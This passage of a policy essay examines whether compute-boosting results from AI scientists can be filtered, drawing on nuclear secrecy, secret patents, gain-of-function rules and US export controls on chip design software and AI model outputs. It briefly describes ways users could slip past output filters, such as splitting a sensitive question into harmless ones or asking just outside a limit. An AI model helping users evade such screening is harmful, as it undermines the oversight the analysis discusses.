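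That starting workforce matters because r applies to all the research ever done, not to one year's effort. If annual spending on hardware research began to grow at 17% instead of about 5%, Davidson calculates that operations per dollar would take more than ten years to start improving at the full new rate. A sudden jump in the number of researchers would have a faster effect. If doubling chip performance took a million researcher-years and two million equally capable AI researchers became available, they could finish the research in six months, provided laboratories and factories could keep up.

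The argument so far assumes that nobody automates software research. Restricting a single engineering AI wouldn't ensure that, because other developers could use its chips to automate software research themselves. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how progress in one field speeds up research in others, and how the resulting economic growth pays for more research. In a simple simulation where software research was fully automated but only 5% of the work in other sectors was, growth still became explosive, heading towards infinity within six years. Hardware research didn't have to accelerate by itself, because software research supplied most of the feedback.

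## Can results that add computing power be told apart from general science?

The operators of a physics or materials AI might want its help with batteries and medical scanners without speeding up the chip technology loop. They could try to withhold any result that would add compute, but they would need a way to recognise such results, most of which also have ordinary uses.

### Four tests and three results

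Suppose the AI produces a metal film 5 nm thick with unusually low resistance, which could be used in chip wiring or displays. It also invents a paste that fills the tiny gaps between a hot component and its cooler and conducts heat better than existing pastes. Finally, it writes an optimiser (a program that searches for the best solution to a problem) that is faster than competing optimisers on many kinds of problem.

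Each of these could add compute. The new paste, for example, would be just as useful in an electric car, but it could also let a chip run at higher power. The 1,000-watt chip in the cooling example can be at most 40 °C hotter than its coolant and has a total thermal resistance of 0.04 °C per watt. If the old paste accounts for 0.01 of that and the new one halves its share, the total falls to 0.035, and the same coolant can handle a chip of 40 / 0.035 = 1,143 watts, or 14% more.

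| Test | Thin film | Paste | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the question about chips? | Passes as metal physics | Passes as heat transfer | Passes as mathematics |
| Does the user want it for AI hardware? | Passes if a display maker asks | Passes if a car maker asks | Passes if an airline asks |
| Does a measured property exceed a limit? | Stopped | Stopped, even for cars | No obvious property to measure |
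| Is it close to production? | Passes as a laboratory sample | Stopped, even for cars | Stopped, even for airlines |

A topic test is the easiest to apply, because a program can check the question before the AI starts. But someone who wants a better chip wire can ask how electrons scatter at a metal surface without mentioning chips. Operators could catch that question by banning all questions about thin conducting films, but that would also block research on solar cells, displays and sensors.

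A purpose test depends on users being honest and knowing what others will do with the result. A display maker could ask for the film in good faith and publish the result in a paper, which a chip company could then read. The test would also lead the operators to refuse to discuss an ordinary paste with anyone who mentioned an AI data centre.

Measured properties work better for the film. Suppose operators hold back any conductor thinner than 6 nm with a resistivity below 50 microohm-centimetres. This rule would cover the niobium phosphide film that Khan and colleagues made, but not if operators counted the niobium layer underneath, which raises the resistivity to about 51. A user could also ask for a film just outside the limit and make the last improvement without the AI.

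The optimiser is harder to measure because its speed depends on the problem. A good score on airline timetables is weak evidence that it will do well on macro placement. The optimiser might also help train neural networks, in which case it would make algorithms more efficient as well as improve hardware.

Under the production test, operators withhold results that include instructions a factory could follow. They would release the film, which still needs years of development, but not the paste or the optimiser, which a company could sell or run almost immediately. Operators who applied the test strictly would hold back nearly every useful paste and program.

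### Why most alarms would be false

Even a fairly accurate filter would mostly stop harmless work if few results mattered for compute. Nobody seems to have measured the real share, so suppose it is 2%. The filter catches 90% of the results that matter and wrongly flags 5% of the others. For 10,000 results, that gives:

| | Flagged | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matters for compute | 180 | 20 | 200 |
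| Doesn't matter | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 alarms are right, or about 27%. Operators could have a person check every alarm. If that person were as accurate as the filter and made mistakes unrelated to the filter's, operators would withhold 162 relevant results and about 25 harmless ones, so 87% of the decisions to withhold would be right. But the two checks together would miss 38 relevant results, compared with 20 for the filter alone.

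American patent reviewers faced a similar problem in the Second World War. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) describes how patent examiners picked out applications related to national defence and sent them to technical staff from war agencies, who ordered secrecy for about 25% of the applications they evaluated in 1941 and 40% in 1945. By the staff's judgement, the examiners were right to refer an application about as often as in the example. The figures don't show how many sensitive inventions the examiners missed.

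Sensitive applications are harder to pick out in peacetime. Gross reports 1,171 secrecy orders among 5.8 million patent applications between 2005 and 2015, or about 0.02%. If those were the only sensitive ones, the filter in the example would correctly flag 1,054 of them and wrongly flag about 290,000 other applications.

### Nuclear data that is born secret

Nuclear law uses a very broad topic test. Since 1946 the United States has treated data as secret until the government releases it if the data is about making nuclear weapons, producing the material for them or using that material for energy. The government applies this even to an idea that a private citizen has at home, so people call such data "born secret".

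*The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980) recounts how Congress first tried to separate science from its applications. The original bill promised free circulation of "basic scientific" information, which included results, and allowed limits on "related technical" information, which covered the methods of achieving them. The Senate committee dropped this distinction after months of hearings. Richard Hewlett, the Department of Energy's chief historian, later called it unworkable.

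The broad rule held back a lot of ordinary science. The Atomic Energy Commission took more than a year to release any substantial amount of wartime research. In August 1948 it lifted restrictions on mathematics, instruments and much of physics and biology, but still prevented open work on uranium, plutonium and reactors.

By 1963 the commission also worried about releasing too much. Companies were developing devices that could help produce weapons material, even though their purposes were unrelated to nuclear technology. Lawyers called the commission's proposed rules for private research too vague, so its attorneys drafted more precise definitions in 1967. Other staff objected that these left too many loopholes.

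Withholding results can reveal which research matters. In April 1940 American scientists agreed to stop publishing atomic research that might help Germany. Two years later a Soviet physicist, Flyorov, noticed that the leading names had disappeared from the journals. He concluded that the Americans had made the work secret, and urged Stalin to build a uranium bomb. If an AI company published thousands of materials but never a good metal for chip wires, its rivals might similarly conclude that it was keeping that work secret.

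A reviewer who checks results one at a time can also miss what they reveal together. In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government didn't argue that the author had seen secret documents, and some of the facts were already public. The judge blocked the article because it contained vital concepts he hadn't found in public sources, and he thought it might help a country "by-pass blind alleys". The government dropped the case after someone else published similar material. By then its own experts had confirmed in court papers that the article was broadly correct.

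The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, reports that the U.S. government last classified privately produced nuclear information in 2001. Secrecy is also expensive. *Restricted Data*, the Los Angeles Review of Books' review of a history of nuclear secrecy, puts American spending on all classification, nuclear and otherwise, at roughly $20 billion a year.

### Secret patents

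The US Patent Office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency believes disclosure would harm national security. An order lasts a year, and the agency can have it renewed (Federal Register, 2025).

Reviewers have used numerical thresholds for some technologies. A 1971 list described by the Federation of American Scientists called for review of solar cells more than 20% efficient and energy conversion systems more than 70–80% efficient. Many rooftop solar panels now exceed 20%, so the old limit would cover a household product. A limit for AI chips would go out of date much faster. Operations per dollar have recently grown 32% a year, and at that rate a chip with twice today's figure would be ordinary in about two and a half years.

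The best evidence on whether secrecy orders work comes from Gross's study of the Second World War, when the Patent Office issued more than 11,000 of them and then cancelled nearly all at the end of 1945. Gross traced new technical words from the titles of secret patents and found that their use in other patents and in books jumped in 1945, relative to new words from patents that were never secret. This suggests the orders kept technology out of print, though other wartime security measures may have helped, and spying wouldn't show up in word counts.

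The orders also slowed later invention. Among companies outside the government's main research programme, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940, which had stayed secret for longer. Gross compared each group with ordinary patents from the same year and field, and found that the gap was mostly in inventions from the next few years. New chemical terms from secret patents were almost absent from Du Pont's 1944 and 1946 catalogues. Someone trying to slow hardware might want to prevent follow-up inventions, but holding back the paste would also delay better electric cars.

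A secrecy order could outlast its purpose. The House committee describes radar-absorbing tiles made by Conductron, which said the tiles also had commercial uses. The Air Force declassified the tiles in September 1970, when it was facing a bill of about $650,000 to destroy secret scrap. The secrecy order on the patent application stayed in force until February 1975.

The number of secrecy orders in force is still growing. According to Aftergood, in *Invention Secrecy Activity*, agencies imposed 356 new orders in the 2024 financial year, up from 125 the year before, and cancelled 40, leaving 6,471 in force. Squires (2026) told Congress that there were about 475,000 patent applications in 2025, 2% more than in 2024, so the new orders affected roughly one application in 1,300.

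### Life-science research

Life-science rules now focus on what an experiment could produce. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The ban covers work with a biological agent if the work could seriously harm society and either aims at or has a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily or resist treatment. Earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, according to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026).

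Researchers first judge their own projects. An outside board reviews borderline proposals and may audit up to 25% of the cases in which researchers said the rules didn't apply. In the base-rate example, a random audit of a quarter of the 9,330 released results would take about 2,330 checks and find, on average, only five of the 20 that mattered.

There is little evidence that such reviews catch the right experiments. Reason (2025), a magazine critical of the earlier rules, reports that a panel set up under a 2017 policy reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them, and that some of the most controversial work never reached the panel. The new policy has no record yet, because agencies have until January 2027 to issue their own guidance. Specialists quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) warn that the new policy could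 leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. ASPR, the federal health-preparedness office, says in its summary of the policy (2026) that the government doesn't intend it to impede basic or applied research.

An operator could write a similar list for compute, with outcomes such as less energy per operation or more heat removed from a chip. The list would cover the paste whatever its stated purpose. But making a virus spread more easily is usually harmful in itself, while a better wire is also useful in phones and hospital computers. Reviewers would have to estimate how much each result would add to AI compute and weigh that against its other uses.

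The biology policy also exempts most purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, until someone plans to make one. A similar exemption for compute research would cover RTL code and the optimiser, even though the optimiser is useful without anyone making a physical object.

### Screening what AI scientists produce

*SciTrace* (2026) describes a system that checks an AI scientist's plan, experiments and draft paper. Warnings carry over between stages, so a risky plan leads to closer checks on the experiment. At the last stage, a language model looks for dangerous details such as synthesis routes and code for cyberattacks. An operator could add chip-manufacturing recipes to that list, but would still have to decide which results count as adding computing power. The record carried between stages might also expose a user who split one sensitive question into several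 harmless ones.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues against controls based solely on a scientific field or its vocabulary. It favours controls on dangerous abilities, users and actions, including limits on releasing exceptionally dangerous procedures. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) notes that many AI safety practices don't yet suit scientific agents, and suggests that a person explicitly authorise any physical experiment an AI initiates. That rule would let operators stop a promising wire material before anyone made it. These proposals address harms such as biological weapons, and none seems to treat extra compute as a danger.

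### Recipes and tacit skill

Telling results that add computing power apart from general science is most realistic for the detailed documents used in chip manufacturing. A manufacturing recipe gives the temperatures, gas flows and timings for a particular machine. Design rules list the smallest widths and gaps that a particular process can print, and process data record which settings produced working chips. A scientist studying metals or a car maker buying paste needs none of this. If a filter for such documents wrongly flagged only 0.5% of harmless results instead of 5%, about 79% of its flags would be correct.

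Operators could then publish what a material does without revealing how to make it. The House committee gives the example of a US Navy paint from the Second World War that let ships stay at sea for 18 months instead of six. A Navy patent lawyer said in 1950 that someone given a barrel of it couldn't copy it within a reasonable time. The patent application, however, was "a book which tells the complete story".

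A factory depends partly on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and rarely write down. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes tacit knowledge as one of the main historical safeguards against misuse of dangerous science. Forethought points out that chip research depends on it too. A paper on a promising film would therefore add no computing power until somebody with the right skills developed the film for manufacturing.

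The need for hands-on skill protects much less against chip companies than against an amateur trying to make a pathogen, because TSMC and its suppliers already have the skills and are the most likely to use the film. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* warns that AI scientists connected to automated laboratories may let people do without hands-on skill. When a robot grows a film, its control software can record every setting, so some of what a technician once knew from experience ends up in a file that anyone can copy.

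### Basic results whose uses appear later

In basic research, operators may find no sign of how a result will later be used. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in late 1938, and the news spread around the world more than a year before American scientists agreed to stop publishing. Fuchs published the first version of the thin-film resistance formula in 1938 too, twenty years before engineers built the first integrated circuit, so no filter could have flagged it as relevant to computer chips.

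Operators could hold back all basic results until their uses were clear, but that would defeat most of the purpose of running a scientific AI. They could instead release the results and rely on the long delay before a new material reaches a factory. If they noticed a use in that time, they could withhold the AI's help with the recipe, though other researchers could work it out from the published science. Floyd Abrams, a press lawyer, told the House committee's 1980 hearings that published material can't effectively be "later rebottled as a secret".

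## Export controls on chip design software and AI-generated know-how

American export law already restricts some of what an engineering AI might produce. Exporters need a licence to send certain chips, or the software and know-how needed to make them, to some countries. This lets the government stop a foreign rival from receiving a better circuit without keeping it from everyone.

### Goods, software and technology

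The main US export rules for products with both civilian and military uses are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The EAR cover physical goods, software and "technology", which means information necessary for developing, producing or using an item. A drawing, a list of furnace settings and a spoken explanation can all count as technology.

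BIS keeps a list of sensitive items, each with a classification number. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on that number, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Most products that aren't on the list can go to most countries without a licence.

Sharing technology within the United States can count as an export. If an engineer in California explains a controlled manufacturing process to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen, the law treats this as an export to China, called a deemed export. US permanent residents are exempt.

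Chip design software is a convenient point of control because nobody can lay out billions of transistors by hand and three companies dominate the market. Synopsys and Cadence are American, and the German company Siemens runs its chip design software business mainly from the United States. Customers need regular updates to keep up with new manufacturing processes, and many need licence keys to run the programs. A supplier that stops issuing keys can eventually cut off software a customer has already installed. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* notes that BIS clarified in December 2024 how its controls apply to these keys.

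### The 2022 control on gate-all-around chips

In August 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) announced an export control on software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors. These transistors have a gate on every side of the channel, instead of on three sides as in the previous type of advanced transistor, so they can switch off a smaller channel with less leakage. BIS said such chips are faster, use less energy and resist radiation better, which makes them useful in military satellites as well as commercial products. The software control took effect on 14 October 2022, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *New Export Controls on Semiconductor and Gas Turbine Engine Technologies* (2022).

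The control applies to software "specially designed" for developing gate-all-around chips. It covers programs that turn RTL code into the geometric file a factory uses, and programs that optimise power or timing. But a layout program that works for these chips may work equally well for older ones.

Synopsys therefore asked BIS to confirm that two exemptions in the definition of "specially designed" could exclude software from the control, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Semiconductor Companies Seek Clarity on New BIS ECAD Software Control* (2022). One exempts software that its maker developed for both controlled and uncontrolled products. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens also jointly asked how the definition applied to software common to both kinds of chip. If BIS read the exemption broadly, the control would cover little more than specialised add-ons, but if BIS read it narrowly, the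 control could cover tools that engineers use for ordinary chips.

In September 2024 BIS added a control on the technology for developing or producing gate-all-around chips, so exporters need permission to pass on the know-how as well as the software.

### The letters of May 2025

BIS can also impose a licence requirement by writing to a company, without publishing a rule. In late May 2025 it wrote to Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, requiring licences for EDA software and related technology going to China. The letters covered much more than the 2022 control, including ordinary design tools that the companies had been free to sell there.

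On 2 July BIS withdrew the requirement with immediate effect, less than six weeks after the first letter. The withdrawal was part of a trade truce in which China agreed to ease its export restrictions on rare earths, metals that many manufacturers need. The software was still as useful for designing AI chips as it had been in May, so the government was using the control partly as a bargaining tool.

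### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since 19 November, makes it harder for a foreign company that already has a design to get an advanced chip manufactured or to rent American-designed chips abroad. It also removes a control on AI models that the bureau had never enforced.

**Foundries and foreign designers.** A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes a January 2025 rule for logic chips made with "16/14 nanometre" or more advanced processes. Foundries and packaging companies must presume that such a chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise.

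The South Korean newspaper Electronic Times (2026) describes three ways to overcome that presumption that were available before November. The US government could approve the designer, the foundry could itself verify the chip, or an approved packaging company could confirm that the chip had fewer transistors than a set limit, normally 30 billion. The new rule closes the second and third routes to designers based in China, Russia and other countries of concern, or with a parent company there. It also closes them to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

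According to Electronic Times, BIS wanted to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and dividing AI chips into parts that stay below the transistor limit. For example, a company could split a design with 50 billion transistors into two chips with 25 billion each.

*TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that TSMC responded by halting affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets an American licence. These customers can generally still use 28- and 40-nanometre processes if their chips don't need high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Some Chinese AI chip designers used TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the rule took effect. The list of approved designers includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and MediaTek, but no company from mainland China.

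The rule also affects chips that have little to do with AI. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, warns of disruption to chips for smartphones, televisions and cars. An unapproved Chinese designer may now need a licence for even a slow 16-nanometre television chip, while an approved Taiwanese designer could have a similar chip made without one.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud wasn't an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent accelerators abroad that it couldn't buy. In guidance from May 2025, BIS (2025) warned that such access might need a licence if the supplier knew the customer would train AI for weapons of mass destruction or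 military intelligence.

The new rule applies whatever the customer is training, apart from an exemption for commercial recommender systems such as those of online shops. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre that it knows will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The units are trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. At about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, an H100 counts for

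1,000 × 16 = 16,000

so the threshold is equivalent to about 750 of them. If those chips ran for 100 days at 40% of their peak speed, they would perform 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly an eighth of Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4. A Chinese company can still rent enough compute to train a sizeable engineering AI, though not one of today's leading models.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among several sites. Operators that already meet the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

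Anyone who has a model's weights (its trained parameters) can run it independently. In January 2025, as part of its AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security created a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, those that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train. National Law Review notes that the control didn't cover weights that a developer had already published for anyone to download.

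The November rule formally removes this control. Even if BIS had kept and enforced it, a specialised chip-design model could easily have fallen below the threshold, which was about 21 times the compute Ricursive used in its main training run for Ripple.

### Is an AI model's advice a controlled export?

Suppose a user in Shanghai asks an American company's hosted model how to make a multiplier smaller or deposit a very thin metal film. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing export control law can apply to the answer. The law defines technology by what the information is for, so it doesn't matter whether an engineer or an AI system produced it.

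The controls on technology normally apply only to information that is "required" for a listed item, meaning the part peculiarly responsible for the features or performance that put the item on the list. A general explanation of multipliers wouldn't qualify. A new multiplier design that made an AI chip fast enough to be controlled might qualify, but a designer could also use it in a camera. BIS doesn't seem to have ruled on a case like this.

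Under a separate rule, an exporter needs a licence even for unlisted technology if it knows that the technology will help a Chinese factory develop or produce advanced chips. A recipe for an ordinary metal film could therefore need a licence if the user mentioned such a factory, though a careful user wouldn't mention it.

The regulations don't cover published information, which must be available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, as textbooks and open websites are. A model can repeat such material to anyone. Just Security points out that a model can also combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published, and that sending an answer to one user doesn't publish it. An answer that combines public facts in a new way is hard to classify.

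The regulations also exclude the results of fundamental research, which is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and for which the researchers haven't accepted secrecy for commercial or national security reasons. If a university team uses an AI to discover a low-resistance film and intends to publish the discovery, the team can discuss it with Chinese colleagues. A company that keeps the same discovery as a trade secret can't rely on the exclusion. A private answer from a commercial model normally wouldn't qualify either, because the company and the customer may have no intention of publishing it.

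A transfer also requires a release, in which a foreign person sees or receives the technology. BIS has long held that letting a foreign customer use software on an American server is not an export, as long as the customer can't download the software and receives no code, licence key or controlled technology. A hosted version of GPT-Synopsys could run design tools for foreign customers under this interpretation. But if it sent a customer a controlled circuit it had invented, the interpretation would no longer apply.

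These are the likely results for four answers to a user in China:

| Answer | Likely status |
|---|---|
| A textbook explanation of a multiplier | Published, so outside the regulations |
| An unpublished recipe for an ordinary thermal paste | Probably unlisted, so usually no licence needed |
| A new circuit that makes a controlled AI chip faster | Possibly controlled, depending on how much of the chip's speed it explains |
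| An unpublished process for making gate-all-around transistors | Controlled |

If an answer is controlled, somebody must be legally responsible for exporting it. Just Security argues that this is probably the company that developed and runs the model, because it decides who gets access and what safeguards to use. Civil liability doesn't depend on intent, so the company might be liable even if a user tricked the model into answering. A developer could reply that the user created the technology and that it supplied only computing power, which BIS said in 2009 wasn't an export. That defence seems reasonable when the model reformats a user's own RTL code, but weak when the model invents the circuit.

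As described in Just Security, the Law Reform Institute tested whether public AI models could produce information covered by a separate set of export rules for weapons. It asked models from four leading American developers direct questions, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. Every model produced information that was probably controlled in at least one category. The institute didn't build anything to check that the answers were right, and it hasn't named the categories, so the test provides little evidence about chip design.

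Developers would find it hard to check every answer before sending it. An expert may need hours to classify one piece of information, and whether it needs a licence also depends on the user's nationality and location, which users can hide. Refusing every question about controlled fields would block much ordinary engineering. The problem also exists inside AI companies, because a foreign employee could receive controlled technology from an unreleased model. Just Security suggests logs, training and limits on access, which universities and defence companies already use.

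Chen (2026), in *Anthropic is complying with a government order*, reports that in June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the company took both models offline to comply. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

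The directive treated access to a hosted model as subject to export controls, although BIS had generally not treated access to hosted software that way. Because the directive applied to everything the two models could do, it didn't settle which individual answers are controlled. Just Security found no authoritative guidance on that question from BIS or from the State Department, which administers the weapons rules.

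### Slowing rivals or helping their suppliers

The case for controlling design software is that it is hard to replace. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua put the combined share of Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens in China's EDA market at more than 70% in 2025. A new supplier has to write the programs, obtain detailed data on each factory's process, and show that chips designed with the programs work. A mistake in the software may appear only after tape-out, so customers have good reason to keep using tools they trust.

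The argument against controls is that they give those customers a reason to switch to domestic software. If a Chinese chip company thinks Washington might cut off its software again, a worse domestic program may be the safer choice. The company's payments then help the domestic supplier improve. In September 2025, two months after BIS withdrew its letters, Synopsys told investors that the restrictions had disrupted the start of new chip designs in China.

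Chinese companies were developing substitutes before the letters. Huawei announced in March 2023 that it and its partners had developed design tools for chips at 14 nanometres and above, which are older processes than leading AI chips use. In October 2025 Qiyunfang, a company linked to the Chinese equipment maker SiCarrier, introduced programs for drawing circuit diagrams and designing circuit boards. Laying out a leading accelerator is much harder than either task.

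Empyrean, China's largest EDA company, had revenue of about 1.22 billion yuan ($170 million) in 2024, up 21% from 2023, while Synopsys had $6.1 billion. If Empyrean kept growing at that rate and Synopsys didn't grow at all, Empyrean would need about 19 years to catch up. Revenue is a rough guide to quality, and the growth can't all be due to export controls, since the Chinese government has its own reasons to support domestic software. Still, the figures suggest that a cut-off would hurt Chinese designers for years, even if it eventually produced stronger competitors.

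AI could shorten that time, because language models can help write EDA tools. They can also improve a circuit directly, which may partly make up for weaker tools. Just Security warns that strict limits on American models would achieve little if Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot offered similar help. A foreign engineer can also download an open model such as Ripple and run it without going through an American company.

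Before the government controls an emerging technology, the law requires it to consider the technology's development abroad, the effect of controls on development in the United States, and whether controls would limit the technology's spread. Cremean (2026), writing in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, applies this test to AI and concludes that export controls bring marginal benefits at best. The case for controls is stronger for EDA software because it has few suppliers. It is stronger still for advanced manufacturing, because a company can't replace TSMC's factories by downloading something. It is too early to tell whether Chinese designers will lose years of progress under the November rule or move quickly to domestic factories.

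### Rules for recipients

None of these controls depends on an AI system's knowledge. A circuit for a controlled chip needs the same licence whether it came from a person, a general-purpose model or a domain-restricted AI with no knowledge of machine learning.

The controls also have little effect on the chip technology loop inside the United States. A chip company doesn't need an export licence to sell a better accelerator to an American AI company. Abroad, the November rule exempts American-owned companies from its new licence requirement for chips going to the five added countries, as long as the exporter reports the transactions.

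This follows from the purpose of the rules. BIS justifies the November rule by citing the danger that foreign adversaries could use advanced AI for weapons, spying and cyberattacks. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) because it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". A government that worried about AI progress everywhere would need to restrict domestic customers too.

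Export controls now require TSMC to examine its customers' owners, packaging companies and shipping routes, and data-centre operators to find out who is using their chips. Similar checks could help enforce a general limit on AI hardware. They would be much less useful for thermal paste, cooling software and most other research results that add compute but don't appear on a control list.
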